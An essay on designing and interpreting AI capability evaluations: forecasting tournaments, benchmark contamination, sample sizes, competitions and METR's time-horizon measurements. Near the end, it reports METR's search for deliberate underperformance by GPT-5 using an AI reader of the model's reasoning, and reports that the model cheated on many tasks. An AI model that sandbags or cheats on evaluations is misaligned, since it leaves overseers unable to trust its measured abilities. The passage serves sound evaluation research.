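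Unlike most wins, this one has a published estimate of how likely it was. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus users, while the Cup was under way, gave a 15% chance that a bot would win it. Any guesses used in Bayes' rule should together imply that figure. Suppose someone had thought it 40% likely that the best AI entrants were as good as the best human ones, and that an AI would win 30% of the time if they were and 5% of the time if they weren't. Those invented numbers give 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 15%. An AI win is six times as likely if the best AI entrants are that good, so the win should have raised that person's belief from 40% to 80%.

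The win is much weaker evidence that the winner is the best forecaster. Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, and Alexander notes that only four of the spring Cup's top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. One AI entrant had dropped to 40th. Most contestants in the 2025 Cup were amateurs, so a high place in a large field can mean less than it seems. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls the Cup's results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He works with Preseen, a company whose AI came third in the spring, so he had an incentive to present the results as more meaningful.

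FutureEval, another Metaculus series, is a more careful comparison. It sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus picked the bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99 shared questions. The professionals had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

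100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
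| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer score, from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), is tiny. It is equivalent to the professionals forecasting 50.13% where the bots forecast 50%. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and the interval in the last row.

The tie is moderate evidence, but not proof, that the two teams are equally good. By the same arithmetic as before, a result this close to zero is about three times as likely if the teams are equal as if the professionals are 5 points better, and about four times as likely as if the bots are 5 points better. The improvement since mid-2025 is much more certain, because 20 points is more than three standard errors.

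The Cup and FutureEval results are compatible. If the best AI systems and the best people are about equally good, an AI will win some Cups, and a team comparison will come out close to even. The results would conflict only if the Cup result meant that AI had overtaken the best human forecasters. In Wilson's ranking of individuals, the top four were all professionals, as were six of the top ten. The tie doesn't apply to bots in general, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals. It's also unclear which bot is best, because the top ten in the spring had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide.

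Most of these are also specialised systems. In the spring, the best bot with a simple standard prompt came 18th of 173. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised ones. So the Cup is better evidence of what developers can build from current models than of what a customer gets by asking a chatbot.

ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, supports the same conclusion as FutureEval. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But some of the benchmark's questions are about events people are already betting on, and for these it shows entrants the market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants (84%) did worse than they would have by repeating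 that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. A good score on those questions has a low likelihood ratio for independent judgement, because a system with no judgement could get one by copying the price.

Evidence from forecasting work itself is thin. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, writes in *Not So Fast* that language models have not equalled its forecasters in work for clients. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion and admits that its sample is small. Clients may also want things that tournaments don't score. De Neufville points out that people making a decision need to know why something is likely and what would change that, which they can't learn from a single probability. They may also ask what will happen if they choose one policy over another, and Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still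 have to test.

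## How to design capability evaluations

An evaluation gives strong evidence of an ability when a system without that ability has few ways to score well. Evaluators can block most of the ways described so far, but each fix has drawbacks. These drawbacks are probably a bigger obstacle than ignorance of the fixes, few of which are new. Dhar and colleagues sorted 257 papers on evaluating language technology, published from 1981 to 2024, into 22 recurring concerns, and found that research checklists leave out many of these concerns.

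### New tasks, used once

OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified partly because its tasks had found their way into training data. Evaluators can avoid this by writing tasks after the models' training ends. Some contests go further and use answers that nobody knows when entries close. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, describe two:

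- In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before any laboratory had found out. The organisers waited months and then scored the predictions against newly published results.
- The Konwinski Prize freezes entrants' models for three months, then tests them on software bugs that people reported in the meantime.

Testing predictions against later findings delays the results and gives organisers less control over the tasks. CAFA's organisers could score only the proteins that laboratories happened to study in the months after the submission deadline, which may not be typical. New tasks can also be easier or harder than last year's, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

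A new test set doesn't stay new if entrants keep getting scores on it. ARC Prize's organisers gave out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and nobody can now say how much tuning contributed to the results. Scoring entrants only once on a final set prevents this, but the organisers then need new tasks for every round. Sculley and colleagues propose a stricter rule that treats a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. They accept that other researchers then can't repeat the test exactly. Those researchers would have to repeat the procedure with new tasks.

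The test set that entrants use during development stays useful for longer if the leaderboard reveals little, as the Ladder does by reporting only clear improvements. But limited feedback also makes it harder for developers to see what their model gets wrong. An evaluator can help by giving detailed results on a separate practice set and a single score on the test set. Allouah and Duchi's attacks produced false winners about twice as often when the leaderboard revealed results on several tasks, which is a reason to report only one score.

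### What entrants should declare

Because the best result from many attempts is weaker evidence than the result of a single attempt, evaluators should fix the number of attempts in advance or publish every result. Among other remedies, the review by Dhar and colleagues suggests graphing performance against development budget, which also lets readers compare two methods at equal effort. These rules are hard to enforce, because a company can try many versions on its own similar tasks before it enters.

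Evaluators should also report two results, one with a harness common to all models and one with the developer's best harness, because the choice of harness alone changed some ARC-AGI-3 scores by tens of points. Producing both costs roughly twice as much as producing one, and someone has to check that the developer's harness doesn't contain solutions.

Developers should disclose any training on similar tasks, since such training accounted for nearly all of newer models' lead on two language benchmarks. But they treat their training data as trade secrets. Giving an outside evaluator confidential access is a partial solution, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic showed METR internal evidence but could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.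 METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the conclusions themselves.

### How many items a test needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether one model is 2 percentage points better than another. A common standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the models are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. If the true difference is 2 points, the test will detect it 80% of the time. Meeting this standard requires the true difference to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

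The best method is a paired test, which compares the two models item by item. If exactly one model is right on a share d of the items and the true difference is δ, the number of items needed is

n = 2.80² × (d − δ²) / δ²

For d = 10% and δ = 2 points, this gives 7.85 × 0.0996 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,950, or about 2,000 items.

If each model takes a separate test, chance variation in item difficulty no longer cancels out. With both accuracies near 80%, the variance per item is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 instead of about 0.10, and each model needs 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.0004 ≈ 6,300 items. An evaluator who has only the two models' total scores on a shared test has to use the same cautious figure, because the totals don't show how often the models disagreed.

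Many well-known test sets are much smaller. The table shows the smallest true difference each could detect with 80% power, assuming the same 10% disagreement and 80% accuracy throughout. In practice, both figures vary from test to test.

| Test set | Items | Paired test | Total scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 50,000 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |
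| MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 5,000 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| GSM1k | 1,205 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.9 points | 7.1 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.8 points | 12.4 points |
| ARC-AGI-2, final ranking | 120 | 7.8 points | 14.5 points |

A one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is close to meaningless by itself, because a paired test would need about 7,800 items to detect a difference that small. Halving the difference quadruples the number of items needed.

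Paired tests need each model's result on every item, but developers often publish only totals. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine older models, for which only totals were available. After correction for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. If those two models disagreed on 10% of the questions, a paired test would put that lead at three standard errors, which is fairly convincing. The totals alone can't establish the ranking, though it may well be right. Publishing item-level results has almost no downside if the test is already public. For a hidden test, the organiser can run the paired comparison and publish only the outcome.

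The formula also assumes that items are independent, and in many tests they aren't. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculated that the standard error of one model's score on DROP was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 that the usual formula gives. This means the 9,622 questions provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The problem may be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. An evaluator who used such standard errors to plan a test would need roughly three to six times as many items to reach the intended precision.

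### When to run a model again

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so its score depends on the run as well as on the choice of questions. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, and random variation between answers accounts for two-thirds of the score's variance. Averaging K runs per question reduces the variance to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-run value, so four runs halve it.

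Doubling the number of questions would also halve the variance, with half as many runs in total. Repeated runs are therefore a poor substitute for more questions unless new questions cost more to write than to run. Repeated runs may be worthwhile for ARC-AGI-3, which has only 55 semi-private games, but four full tests of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness would cost over $100,000.

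Repeated runs also show whether a model succeeds every time or only sometimes. Partly for this reason, Miller advises against lowering a model's randomness setting just to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes how the model behaves, so the test would measure a different system from the one people use.

### Checking scores against real work

Large, clean tests can still measure the wrong thing. In METR's study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's automated tests. An evaluation should therefore include an outside measure of practical success, at least for a sample of tasks.

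That measure needs room to improve. The developers in Hua's study were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests, so a better model could hardly raise the figure. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoided this problem because participants could nearly always make their script a little faster. The pilot also assigned the models at random, so keener or more skilled people couldn't choose the newer one. But each participant spends a working day on a single task, and results on one task are weak evidence about others. A study of 20 tasks with ten people on each would need 1,600 hours of skilled work, and newer models might replace the ones under test before it ended.

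### The case for competitions

A well-run competition already follows many of these rules. Sculley and colleagues go further, arguing that the field should treat competitions as the gold standard for evaluating generative AI. Most of them work at Kaggle, which Google owns, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument is serious.

The traditional way to evaluate a machine learning model draws training and test items from the same source, and a good score shows that the model can handle more items of that kind. But a language model trained on much of the internet may have seen something close to almost any ordinary test item. Sculley and colleagues therefore want tasks unlike anything in the model's training data, and such tasks lose their value once they become known. A standing benchmark tests models one after another, so later models may have trained on its tasks. In a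 competition, everyone enters at the same time, while the tasks are still new. Entrants can also submit their programs for the organiser to run on machines without internet access, which keeps the test items hidden.

Competitions also attract thousands of people who look for flaws in the data. In a Kaggle contest on detecting artificial signals in radio-telescope recordings, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so entrants could predict the labels from the timestamps alone. As Sculley and colleagues say, entrants often find leaks quickly and share them, but an entrant who finds one also has a reason to keep quiet. The stolen answers in the pet-adoption contest stayed hidden for nine months after it closed.

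Competitions use up expensive tasks, and a contest that runs every entry offline excludes the strongest commercial models because their owners won't hand them over. Running those models on their owners' servers means sending the test items there, which counts as a leak under the strict rule. The leak does little harm if the organisers never reuse the tasks, but then they have to pay for new ones each time.

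Competitions also favour tasks that a computer can score, and they reward specialisation. A team can't improve its ranking by making its system useful elsewhere, but it may gain a place by adding 100 more models to a stack. Sculley and colleagues reply that organisers have strong reasons to choose a scoring rule that matches their practical needs. They cite a contest to predict how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade, where entrants improved on the best existing predictions by 25% in four weeks. The organisers later confirmed that the winning methods also worked on much longer molecules. That is a good result, but it comes from one contest, picked by supporters, and Netflix never used the full system that won its prize. Sculley and colleagues themselves list the link between contest results and real-world performance as a subject for further study.

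Finally, a contest only measures what entrants achieved by the deadline. Sculley and colleagues argue that this loses little, because when they combined the top entries after a contest, the result was barely better than the winner. This suggests that the entrants had extracted most of what their methods could from the data. It doesn't rule out a better method appearing a month later, since entries that all use similar methods would also gain little from being combined. Organisers can at least compare one year's contest with the next by running the previous winners on the new tasks.

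The argument is strongest on leaks, where competitions have an advantage over standing benchmarks, but competitions are no better at measuring usefulness or breadth.

### A current example

FutureEval, the forecasting series run by Metaculus, follows several of these rules. Nobody can leak the answers, because the events haven't happened yet. Metaculus chose the spring 2026 team of bots on different questions from the ones used to compare it with the professionals, which avoided the winner's curse. It also ran bots with identical instructions alongside bots built by outside developers, which is similar to testing with both a common harness and the developers' own. Metaculus repeats the contest with new questions, so one lucky round matters less.

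Its main weakness is its small number of questions. With a standard error of about 3.2 points, the summer 2026 round could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more between the bots and the professionals. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about three times as many questions. The results also arrive only after the events, and nobody can fairly enter a newer model in an old round once the answers are public.

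### Choosing a product or judging a danger

The right design depends on how the result will be used. A company choosing a product needs to know how a model will typically perform, while an official judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know the most it can do, including for people who put a lot of effort into using it.

| Design choice | Choosing a product | Judging a danger |
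|---|---|---|
| Attempts | As many as a user would make | As many as an attacker could afford |
| Harness | The one that customers get | The best that anyone can build |
| Extra training | Only what the buyer plans to do | Whatever an attacker could add |
| Safeguards | On | Off, in case an attacker gets around them |
| Main result | Average score and reliability | Best genuine success, and the effort spent |

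Picking the best of 100 attempts would badly mislead the company, but it is reasonable for the official if an attacker could also recognise which attempt had worked. A genuine success sets only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone with a better harness might get more from it.

A failure is much weaker evidence than a success. Suppose a model can break into a network in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who makes ten independent attempts will see no success 60% of the time, while an attacker who makes 50 will succeed at least once 92% of the time. Evaluators can make a failure more informative by making more attempts, improving the harness, training the model on the task and giving it hints. If the model still fails, they have some reason to think it lacks the ability, but this work is expensive and it isn't obvious when to stop.

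A model might also fail on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes METR's search for this before the release of GPT-5. An AI system read the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. The search also found many cases of the model cheating on tasks, and successes obtained that way don't set a lower bound on the capability being tested. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

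### What METR finds hard to measure

METR measures progress mainly by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Testing such capable models requires very long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report*, the tasks behind the original figures had mostly taken people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones.

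Long tasks are expensive because people have to do them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two people to complete each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. If horizons continue to double every 3.6 months and the tasks have to keep pace, this cost will rise tenfold in a year.

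New tasks also change what the test measures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that updating the task collection slightly changed the quantity being estimated, because METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a model has crossed a limit set in hours.

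Equal multiples of task length don't mean equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Work without a checkable answer is even harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers judged evaluations designed by AI and rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The models appear to have improved, but a few experts' ratings on a scale of a few broad categories aren't enough to establish how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to determine. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*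 found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

METR also has limited staff and time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may publish a model's result long after release or skip the model. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the newest models' horizon grows by almost half during a two-month delay.

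For some important decisions, METR has to rely partly on what the developer tells it. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on the model's strong result on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain.
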